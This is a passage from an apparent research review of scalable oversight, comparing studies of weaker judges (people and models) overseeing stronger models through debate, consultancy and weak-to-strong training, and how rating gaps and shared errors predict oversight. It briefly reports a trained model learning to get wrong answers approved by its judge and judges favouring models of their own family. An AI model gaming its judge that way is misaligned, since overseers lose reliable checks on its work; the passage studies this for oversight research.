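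| 1600 and 1800 | 64% | 9% |

Engels and colleagues found unequal slopes in all four games, so their results imply that the gap in general rating isn't enough to predict oversight. If both sides improve and the gap stays fixed, overseers should do better in Mafia, Debate and Wargames but worse in Backdoor Code. For the same reason, their estimates for chains of overseers depend on how capable the first overseer is.

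### Holding the gap fixed

Many experiments can't test the gap account because they weaken the judge while keeping the overseen model the same, which both widens the gap and lowers the judge's own level. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a judge model approved its answers. With a weaker judge, the model learned sooner to get wrong answers approved. The gap account predicts this, but so does a *judge account*, in which only the judge's own quality matters.

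The gap also changed during training, while the judge stayed the same. The trained model began slightly below the judge, which solved about 66% of the problems, but soon overtook it, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. When the model also had to criticise its own answers in a debate, it still overtook the judge, but the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The effect of a widening gap therefore depends on the oversight method, so each method needs its own curve.

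To separate the two accounts, researchers need a *crossed design*, which pairs several judges with several models. The smallest version has two judges and two models. The table gives the success rates that the gap account predicts.

| | Model rated 1200 | Model rated 1400 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rated 1000 | 24% | 9% |
| Judge rated 1200 | 50% | 24% |

The top-left and bottom-right pairings have the same rating gap at different rating levels. If the bottom-right result were 40%, the gap alone would not be enough to predict oversight on this task. The ratings have to come from other data, because fitting them to these four results would hide part of the discrepancy.

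*Variation in Verification* had 15 models check one another's answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Judges' ability to recognise correct solutions hardly depended on which model wrote them. On hard mathematics problems, better solvers were barely better judges, and judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%. If stronger models' errors are harder to spot and stronger judges are little better at spotting them, oversight of hard problems should get worse as the judge and the model it checks improve by the same amount.

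The study also found that GPT-4o's advantage as a judge over a much smaller model shrank when the answers came from stronger models. This is weaker evidence against the gap account than it looks, because that account also predicts some shrinkage. Suppose a strong judge catches 68% of a weak model's errors and a weak judge catches 50%. If the strong judge catches only 17% of a stronger model's errors, Elo's formula implies that the weak judge catches 9%. The strong judge's advantage falls from 18 percentage points to 8, although the rating gap between the judges hasn't changed.

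### Twelve pairings of judge and trained model

Wang designed an experiment to separate the gap account from the judge account. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges in 12 combinations. Wang measured each judge's quality by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a random correct answer a higher score than a random wrong one. The curve shows how many correct and wrong answers a judge accepts as it becomes less strict.

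As before, the gap is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the trained model's accuracy at solving problems before this training. A gap of zero has no clear meaning, but the pairings can still be ranked by gap. Wang's main outcome is the depth of exploitation, which is the rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, divided by the largest possible rise. A judge that accepted 26.5% of wrong answers at first and 86% later has a depth of about 0.8.

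Wang specified two comparisons before the relevant runs.

| Comparison | Judge's size | Trained model's size | Gap | Judge's AUC | Training steps until depth reached 0.5 | Later depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 |

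In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner, contrary to the gap account, and ended up accepting more of the wrong answers. The judge with the higher AUC did better both times, as the judge account predicts. Wang chose the pairs by the ratio of the judge's size to the trained model's and added the log-odds gap later, but the same judge has the larger lead by either measure.

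Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and the depth of exploitation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so better judges tended to be exploited less deeply. The correlation between the gap and depth was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. This favours the judge account, but Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to formally separate the two accounts. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the pairings as independent when many share a judge or a trained model.

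The design also limits the comparison, because for a given trained model the gap is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus a constant. Ranking the judges by gap or by AUC gives the same order, so only comparisons between the two trained models can distinguish the accounts. Under Wang's formula, the gaps range from about 1.8 to 2.7 for the smaller model and from 0.3 to 1.5 for the larger one. These ranges don't overlap, so no pairing of the smaller model had the same gap as a pairing of the larger one.

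Even the gap and the judge's AUC together don't fully predict the outcome. A Qwen judge and a Llama judge of the smaller model had almost the same AUC (0.844 and 0.842), and therefore almost the same gap. The Qwen judge typically reached a depth of 0.5 after 26 steps and the Llama judge after 44. Each judge had four runs, so some of that difference could be chance.

The judge was never clearly weaker than the trained model it judged in Wang's 12 pairings. In eleven pairings it was at least as large, and in the twelfth it was smaller but solved problems about as well. The experiment gives good reason to doubt the gap account, but it doesn't cover the case that matters most for oversight, where the overseen model is much more capable than its overseer.

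### A gap in the right skill

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used judges that were weaker than the debaters. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The judge then said whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

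The study scored judges by macro-F1, an average of how well they identify correct solutions and how well they identify wrong ones. The table gives debate's gain in hundredths of a point, alongside the log-odds gap between the two models' solving rates.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems solved alone | Solving gap | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 0.40 | 14.0 |
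| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 0.38 | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | 0.55 | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 1.33 | 15.7 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 2.46 | 14.0 |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The solving gap doesn't explain why. Two of the programming pairings had almost identical solving gaps, 0.40 and 0.38, but debate helped only one of them. (With a simpler prompt, the gain of 14.0 fell to 7.3, which was still statistically significant.)

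The gap between critic and judge at *classifying* answers as right or wrong did predict the benefit. The critic was clearly better than the unaided judge in the three pairings that benefited. It was slightly worse in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the Qwen3.5-35B pairing.

How much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them did not predict the benefit. This gap was large in every pairing. Debaters that solved 60% to 74% of problems classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly. But a critic's skill at checking adds little if the judge can check just as well.

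The judges also differed in how often they did their own checking. In the three pairings that benefited from a critic, judges did so in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, judges checked less often when they had a critic. The rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31% for the gpt-oss judge and from 61–67% to 25–53% in the other pairing. A better critic might not have helped these judges much, because they tended to summarise its claims instead of testing them.

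Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. Even a measure unrelated to success would, by chance, rank the three successful pairings above the other two one time in ten. Those three were also the most capable pairings, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of the classification gap from that of general capability.

If the finding holds up, the gap account is still partly right. A gap would predict how much debate helps, as long as researchers measure both parties on the skill the method relies on, using the same answers. For debate with a critic, those parties are the critic and the judge, and an ordinary oversight curve doesn't show the gap between them.

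### When judge and model make the same mistakes

Two judge-model pairs with the same capability gap can also differ in how much the judge's mistakes overlap with the model's. Suppose a judge and a model each get 80 of 100 two-option questions right, and the judge accepts the model's answer if it matches the judge's own. The gap is zero, but how many of the model's errors the judge catches depends on how many questions both get wrong.

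| Questions both get wrong | Similarity | Model's errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% |
| 20 | 1 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% |

All three judges give correct verdicts 80% of the time, so an oversight curve would put them at the same point, even though one catches most of the model's errors and another catches none.

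The similarity column corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two test-takers who each answer 80% of two-option questions correctly would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them if their mistakes were unrelated. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends this measure to questions with more options and to models that assign a probability to each option.

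In one study, nine judge models gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after accounting for the scored models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they approved wrong answers that they would have given too.

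The most direct evidence that equal gaps can lead to different results comes from a second experiment by Goel and colleagues, in which weaker models supplied the training labels for stronger ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model improved more when its mistakes differed from its supervisor's. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the researchers still found a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and improvement. That accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation, and it doesn't prove that similarity was the cause.

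*Accuracy Is Not Value*, a theoretical paper by Li and Cai (2026), shows that equally accurate supervisors can produce models that differ in accuracy. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the trained model's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends on whether the model can reproduce the supervisors' largest errors.

Similarity may also explain why oversight depends on the level of the two ratings as well as the gap between them. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and a stronger one among the most accurate judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026)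 found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. If this trend continues, a strong judge will share more blind spots with a strong model than a weak judge shares with a weak model, even when the gap in ratings is the same.

An organisation can reduce the overlap by choosing a judge from a different model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested 37 models and found that checking helped more across families than within one. It also found that stronger models became better at checking other families' work but worse at checking their own. This is encouraging for oversight across companies, though Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage may shrink.

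### One number as a first approximation

Despite these problems, it is reasonable to start with a single gap. Across problems of all difficulties, models that solve more problems also tend to judge better, so a large gap in solving ability is a warning sign even if a small one predicts little. Using a single gap also takes little data. With five or 12 pairings, researchers can't reliably estimate separate effects for the judge's level, the model's level and the similarity of their mistakes.

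Ignoring the level of the ratings may also cause little error when the ratings change only slightly. Suppose judges gain 1 task point per general point and models gain 0.8. If both improve by 100 general points, the gap between their general ratings stays the same, but the judge's lead on the task grows by 20 points, which would raise a 50% success rate to 53%. A test with 100 verdicts has an error of about 35 points, so it would probably miss that change. If both improve by 1,000 general points, the lead grows by 200 and the success rate rises to 76%.

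The difference between two ratings is a sensible first approximation for pairs close to those already tested. It is much less reliable for predicting how well people or models will oversee systems far more capable than today's, which is the main purpose of an oversight curve. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) gives another reason for caution, citing research in which a model with one number per player poorly fitted matches between about 200 chess programs. Oversight is unlikely to be simpler than chess, because it involves two different roles.

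Researchers can keep the gap between the two ratings on the horizontal axis and draw a separate curve for each level of judge. If the curves coincide, a single curve is enough. As with two time limits, detecting a 100-point difference between two pairings with the same gap takes about 200 verdicts from each. Researchers should also report how similar the judge's and model's mistakes are, which they can calculate without collecting more data if both have answered the same questions.

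### When the judge is a person

Almost all this evidence comes from models judging other models, and people and models seem to find partly different things hard. *HUME* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.52 between people's and models' scores on 19 combinations of task and language. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives the example of a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people got right and GPT-4o often got wrong. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people failed on all three attempts.

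If a person and a model judge are equally accurate overall, but the person's mistakes overlap less with those of the model they oversee, the person should catch more of that model's errors. In the earlier table, where everyone is right 80% of the time, a person with a similarity of 0 to the model would catch 16 of its 20 errors, and a model judge with a similarity of 0.5 would catch 8. A curve drawn from model judges alone would then underestimate human overseers. This might partly explain why people gained from debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment while weak model judges did not.

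The person would also wrongly reject 16 correct answers, while the model judge would wrongly reject 8. Such mistakes may become more common as models improve, because people will more often disagree with a model that is right. An overseer who learns to defer in those cases may also start to accept the model's errors.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models made some of the same mistakes on everyday reasoning problems, and that different models' mistakes were remarkably consistent. Where people and models make the same mistakes, replacing a model judge with a person won't remove them.

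These studies compare how well people and models answer questions, but judging another's answer may produce different errors. Researchers could test this by having equally accurate people and models judge the same answers. Comparing the verdicts would show whether the people catch errors that the models miss, and how many correct answers the people reject.

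## Can oversight curves from different studies be compared?

Two studies had people judge debates about questions with two possible answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the figure was 58%. The 2023 debaters were mostly students from a university debating team, arguing about short stories that the judge could not read, while the 2026 debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, arguing about science and technology. Because the debaters and subjects differed, the 26-point gap does not show that human oversight got worse as models improved.

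Most pairs of studies differ this much. Elasky and colleagues don't try to fully reconcile the earlier debate results, because the studies used different rules, tasks and judges. Among other studies, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used weak models to train strong ones. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) had four models judge debates on nine tasks. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) scored the debater instead of the judge.

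| Study | How the gap arose | Unit of the gap | Outcome measure | Guessing level | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 (history) | Five-minute limit, or questions outside the judge's expertise | None | Accuracy | 25% | People |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Story hidden from the judge | None | Accuracy and a log score | 50% | People |
| Burns and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Small model supervises a large one | Computing power used in training | Performance gap recovered | 50% on language tasks | Models |
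| Khan and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Story hidden from the judge | Debater's Elo rating | Accuracy | 50% | People and models |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Article hidden from the judge, or a weaker judge | Elo rating for debaters, none for judges | Accuracy | 50% | Models |
| Engels and colleagues, 2025 | Weaker overseer | General rating | Win rate | 50% in Debate, near 0% in the other games | Models |
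| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2025 | Weaker judge, with a calculator for some debaters only | Expected agent score | Agent score difference | 0 | Models |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Weaker judge | Solving rates of both models | Macro-F1 | About 50%, depending on the mix of answers | Models |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Non-expert people and weaker models | None | Accuracy before and after | 50% | People and models |

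The studies marked as history used models that are now far out of date, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems. Their designs still matter because later studies copied them. None of the studies with human judges quantified the capability gap between the judges and the model they oversaw.

### The share of a gap that supervision recovers

Burns and colleagues wanted to know whether a strong model trained on a weak model's labels would only learn to copy the weak model's mistakes. They measured three things: the accuracy *w* of the weak supervisor, the accuracy *s* of the strong model after training on the supervisor's labels, and the accuracy *c* of the same strong model after training on correct labels. Their outcome measure, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as a formula, is

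performance gap recovered = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% after training and the ceiling is 90%, training recovers half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, a value of 0.5. A value of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its supervisor.

Although the ratio has no unit, it is hard to compare across studies because it depends on the scale of the scores. The same three scores give a recovery of 50% in raw accuracy but 39% in log-odds, while scores of 60%, 65% and 70% give 50% and 48%. The ratio is also unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 68% and a ceiling of 70%, an error of one percentage point in *s* changes the recovery by 50 percentage points.

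Even when both axes use the same units, the curves slope in different directions. Burns and colleagues used models whose training computation spanned seven orders of magnitude. Making the strong model larger increased the share recovered on 22 language tasks, often to above 50% for the largest models, but reduced it on chess puzzles. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, weak supervision usually recovered only about 10%. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found a steady decline on an image task as the gap widened.

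The training method mattered as much as the task. On the language tasks with the widest gap between the two models, median recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80% when the researchers rewarded the strong model for being confident in its own answers. A reader could be pessimistic or optimistic about the same two models depending on which figure they saw.

The formula can also describe a debate. Michael and colleagues' judges would have scored 50% by guessing, and the researchers put the best achievable score at 92.5% because some questions had flawed answers. Debate recovered 80% of the range between those scores. The comparison format, *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, recovered 56%. But the 80% should not be plotted alongside the results from Burns and colleagues, because they measured what a strong model could do after training,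 whereas a debate study measures how often an overseer's verdict is right.

### Scoring the debater instead of the judge

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that a judge's accuracy is the wrong outcome to measure for most oversight methods. A judge who accepts every answer the model gives would be very accurate on easy questions, because current models usually answer those truthfully, but would provide no oversight. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time.

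Their alternative measures how much better a model does by telling the truth. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the judge gives to the model's answer when the model argues for the truth, and *p*₂ the probability when it argues for a falsehood. Then

agent score difference = ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂

If a judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.

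In their experiment, the researchers replaced the logarithms with squared errors to avoid infinite values. The score then simplifies to 2 × (*p*₁ − *p*₂). If the model argues for each side half the time, the judge's average probability for the right answer is 0.5 plus a quarter of this score.

| Method | Agent score difference | Average probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
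| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

In the right-hand column, debate's advantage over the unaided judge looks fairly small, at three to five percentage points. The column also shows that when the model's side is assigned at random, the squared-error version is a rescaled average of the judge's probabilities. This helps in comparing studies, but an average probability isn't an accuracy. For example, a judge who always gives the right answer a probability of 60% has an average of 60% but an accuracy of 100%.

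The horizontal axis in this study is less useful. The *expected agent score* measures a debater's capability by how much the judge agrees with it after the debate. This score is calculated from the same two probabilities as the outcome, so part of any slope results from the calculation itself. The experiment also had only 100 questions, one judge model and five debaters (counting the same model with and without a calculator as two).

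### One debater and four judges

The idea that debate helps most when the gap is moderate comes from a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated itself, and the judges were the same model, two weaker ones (Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5) and a much weaker one, Gemma 7B. On questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the researchers compared each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone.

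| Judge | Effect of debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.04) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

The pattern rises and falls, but it is based on only four judges and one barely significant improvement. The debater stayed the same, so the gaps are probably in the right order. Their sizes are unknown, so nobody can tell whether the gap for another study's judges would also count as "moderate".

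When the researchers hid an article from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. But all four judges did better when they could read the article themselves than when they relied on debate. Whether debate seems to help therefore depends on whether the judge it is compared with has the article, so a study that reports only "the gain from debate" doesn't give enough information to interpret the result.

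### The same debates judged by people and models

Carro and colleagues come closest to putting people and models on one curve. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, the first statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second is that it funded research into them and then gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements in each pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Human and model judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

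The study collected 507 human judgments in five experiments, but its main result comes from only 92 people. Of these, 38 chose correctly before the debate and 53 afterwards, because 19 switched to the correct answer and four switched away from it. The table compares the 92 people with four of the model judges.

| Judge | Before | After | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds | Share of starting errors removed |
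|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 | +0.66 | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 | +0.52 | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | +0.59 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 | −0.43 | −43% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | −1.06 | −90% |

In percentage points, people gained almost three times as much as GPT-5.2. In log-odds, they gained only slightly more. GPT-5.2 did better on the share of errors removed, since its errors fell from 30 to 19 while people's fell from 54 to 39. (Negative values in the last column mean that the judge made more errors after the debate.)

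Whether the difference is statistically significant also depends on the unit. In percentage points, people's lead over GPT-5.2 is about twice its standard error, which is just enough for significance. In log-odds, the lead is 0.14 with a standard error of about 0.27, so it is not significant. Both standard errors are probably too small, because GPT-5.2 judged nearly every debate twice, with the arguments in a different order.

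The comparison also depends on which people are included. Those 92 started lower than the participants in the other experiments, who started close to 50%. In two of those experiments, people also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48% to 59%, a gain of 10 percentage points or 0.41 in log-odds, which removed 20% of their errors. People still gain more than GPT-5.2 in percentage points, but GPT-5.2 now gains more in log-odds and removes a larger share of its errors.

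#### How large was the gap?

Carro and colleagues support their claim about the capability gap with three kinds of evidence. The debater scored higher than the model judges on public benchmarks, the human judges were not experts in the topics, and each judge's accuracy before the debate shows how much they already knew. The researchers argue that this combination is better than relying on one kind of disadvantage, such as hiding a text from the judge.

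That is a reasonable way to show that a gap exists, but it doesn't measure the gap's size. The study doesn't report the debater's accuracy on these statements, because a debater also has to be able to argue against answers it would otherwise give. Without that figure, researchers can't calculate the gap by subtracting the judges' accuracy from the debater's. They can still rank the judges by their accuracy before the debate, and people rank last.

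Even the ranking doesn't produce a smooth curve. Before the debate, the accuracies of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were within half a percentage point of each other. Afterward, one had improved by about six points and the other had got worse by about six. Neither change is overwhelming evidence on its own (*p* = 0.04 and 0.07 after correction for multiple tests), but the difference between them is much larger than chance would normally produce. A curve with accuracy before the debate on the horizontal axis would put these two judges at almost the same position, so the number of answers they already knew doesn't explain their opposite outcomes.

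For small models, the order of the arguments made a large difference. Gemma-3-4B was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second, for an average of 47.5%. A study that always put the true argument first would have found that debate did Gemma little harm.

#### Beliefs before the debate

The study also handled people's and models' prior beliefs differently, which complicates the comparison more than the choice of unit does. The researchers asked people about the general topic, for instance whether anyone had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. They then kept roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs, removing some responses at random where necessary. This partly explains why people's starting accuracy was so low, since some of them were misinformed and a misinformed judge can do worse than chance.

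Most of the models already knew the facts. The researchers either let them keep their own beliefs, as in the table above, or instructed them to hold a right or wrong one. With assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 started at 52%, much closer to where the people started, and ended at 53%. These figures average the right-belief and wrong-belief groups, which changed differently.

| | Right belief at the start | Wrong belief at the start |
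|---|---|---|
| People, own beliefs | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% |
| GPT-5.2, assigned beliefs | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |

Debate moved people with wrong beliefs towards the truth, but moved GPT-5.2 further towards whatever belief it had been given. This does not necessarily show that people are more open to correction, because the models had instructions both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the result may partly reflect how each model dealt with these conflicting instructions.

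Neither of the two comparisons between people and GPT-5.2 is like for like, because the model starts more than 40 points ahead in one and role-plays beliefs it was told to hold in the other. A fairer test would use questions that models actually get wrong about as often as people do, so that nobody has to be told what to believe.

### What two studies need to have in common

Researchers need shared judges or questions to place a point from one study on another's curve, just as they need common questions to link two tests. Otherwise, a lower success rate could be due to weaker judges, harder questions or more persuasive debaters. A fixed model is the most convenient shared judge, but its weights should be public because a company can withdraw a commercial model.

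The studies also need the *same outcome measure*. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right and a judge accepts every answer. The judge's accuracy is 80%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44 because it catches no wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 to avoid rewarding judges who always give the same verdict. Converting either number into the other requires knowing how many right and wrong answers the judge accepted.

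A judge's confidence can change the picture too. Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities and scored them with this formula, where *p* is the final probability given to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round:

score = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. When GPT-4 played the debaters, human judges got 78% of the answers right but scored −1.20 on average, which is worse than answering 50% and stopping. Part of the loss is the penalty for extra rounds, and judges in all the formats were overconfident when they gave probabilities above 90%.

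Individual and group results shouldn't share a curve either. When Carro and colleagues combined three people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. That is the study's best human result, but it describes a group of three. Bowman and colleagues' headline results for people are also combined votes.

A third requirement is that overseers get the *same help*. Michael and colleagues' judges could question the debaters, see verified quotations and decide when to stop. They judged many debates and learned the right answer after each one. Carro and colleagues' judges each read one finished debate. The studies therefore differed in the judges' practice and control over the debate, as well as in the gap they had to overcome. Tests of AI agents that operate a computer have a similar problem. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that one model can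 look competent or helpless depending on the software around it, so scores are comparable only when that software is fixed and disclosed.

Help can change the gap during an experiment. Each round of the 2023 debates could reveal up to 1.8% of the story, and in an endless debate the judge would eventually read all of it. The researchers added the penalty for extra rounds to prevent this. In debates between people, judges saw 3.5% of the story on average, so the gap stayed wide. A study with longer debates would have a smaller gap even if it hid the same text.

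Finally, the studies need *overlapping gaps*. Suppose that at a gap of 200 points, judges succeed 60% of the time in study A and 50% in study B, a difference of 0.41 in log-odds. If the difference is also 0.41 at a gap of 300, study B's task is probably harder by a constant amount, and a researcher can shift its curve to match study A's. If A covers only gaps up to 200 and B starts at 400, a researcher can't tell how much to shift B, because a drop between the two could come from the wider gap or from a harder task.

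The highest possible score can also differ between studies. Michael and colleagues attribute 13% of the wrong verdicts in debates partly to bad questions. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources, but no experts in the relevant fields checked them. A curve may level off at 90% because of errors in the answer key rather than because the judges can't do better.

### Two pairs of studies

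Khan and colleagues' study and the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues are about as well matched as any two in the table. Both used debates about stories from the same collection, with two possible answers and a judge who couldn't read the story. GPT-3.5 was a judge in both. Kenton and colleagues copied the earlier study's set-up and prompts where they could, but used different models as debaters.

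| Condition | Khan and Kenton | Michael and Carro |
|---|---|---|
| Shared judges or questions | GPT-3.5 as judge, same story collection | None |
| Same outcome measure | Yes, accuracy | Accuracy, but only one study reports each person's change |
| Same help | Nearly | No |
| Overlapping gaps | Probably, on the story questions | Unknown |

In both studies, debate beat both consultancy and an unaided judge on these stories. Because the debaters came from different companies, this is a real replication. More persuasive debaters also made judges more accurate in both studies, although Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect, especially on other tasks.

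It is hard to say how much weaker, because the two sets of Elo ratings have different zeros and come from different judges. GPT-3.5 debated in both studies and could in principle link the two scales, but it is a bad link because the Gemini judges in the later study rated it lower than its general ability would suggest. The researchers suspect that these judges preferred debaters from their own family. Linking the scales through GPT-3.5 would pass that bias on to every other debater's rating. One common debater is also not enough to tell whether a point means the same on both scales.

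GPT-3.5 is more useful as a common judge, because researchers could compare each study's other judges with it. That comparison assumes that changing debaters affects all judges equally, which is doubtful. It also assumes that both studies used the same version of GPT-3.5 and presented the arguments in the same way. When Khan and colleagues showed each debate in only one order, they always put the right answer first, whereas the later study randomised the order. Judges often favour one position, so this alone could create a difference between the studies' results.

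The two studies in the second pair, which opened this section, have no judges, questions or debaters in common, so the 84% and the 58% can't go on one curve. Researchers can still compare debate with consultancy within each study and then see whether the two differences agree.

| | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 74% | 84% | +10 points |
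| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as debater | 80% | 78% | −2 points |
| Carro and colleagues, final accuracy | 49% | 58% | +9 points |
| Carro and colleagues, change in accuracy | −2.5 points | +16.3 points | +19 points |

The differences of 10 and 9 points are close partly by luck. In the later study, the people who read debates had a starting accuracy 10 points below that of the people who had a consultant. Adjusting for this raises debate's advantage to 19 points. The earlier study doesn't have this problem, because nearly all its judges began close to 50%.

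Only the direction of the effect can be compared across studies. People judged better after debates than after consultancies when the debaters were skilled people or Claude Opus 4.5, but not when the debater was GPT-4. Michael and colleagues suggested in 2023 that GPT-4 argued too poorly for debate to help, and that stronger models might change this. The later result fits that suggestion but supports it only weakly, because nearly everything else also changed between the two studies.

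### What to report so that others can link to a study

Most of these problems would be easier to deal with if researchers published every verdict instead of averages. Each row of data would need:

- the judge, the overseen model and its exact version;
- the question, the model's answer and whether it was right;
- the judge's verdict and confidence;
- the order of the arguments and the help the judge had;
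- the time limit and the time actually used.

With rows like these, a later researcher can calculate accuracy, macro-F1 or an average probability, and can fit a rating or item response model, none of which is possible from averages alone. Several of the studies have released data or code, so asking for these rows is realistic.

It is essential to measure judges' accuracy without help, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a high score comes from a good method or a knowledgeable judge. Researchers can ask each judge for an answer before giving help, as Carro and colleagues did, or have judges answer alone in a separate condition, as Kenton and colleagues did. Asking first requires fewer people and shows who changed their mind, but people may stick to their first answer. A separate condition avoids that problem and works well for models, which can answer the same question again with no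 memory of their first answer.

The time a judge uses is easy to record, because most experiments with people run on a website. The number of rounds is a poor substitute for time. In the 2023 study, debates between people averaged 2.7 rounds and human consultancies averaged 4, but a round with two debaters may take a judge a different amount of time than a round with one consultant.

A small set of shared questions would help more than any of these. If each new study added 50 answers that earlier judges had already checked, and ran one old open model as an extra judge, researchers could link the studies directly. The model would cost almost nothing to run. At nine minutes each, the 50 extra human verdicts would take about seven and a half hours, which a study could divide among its participants.

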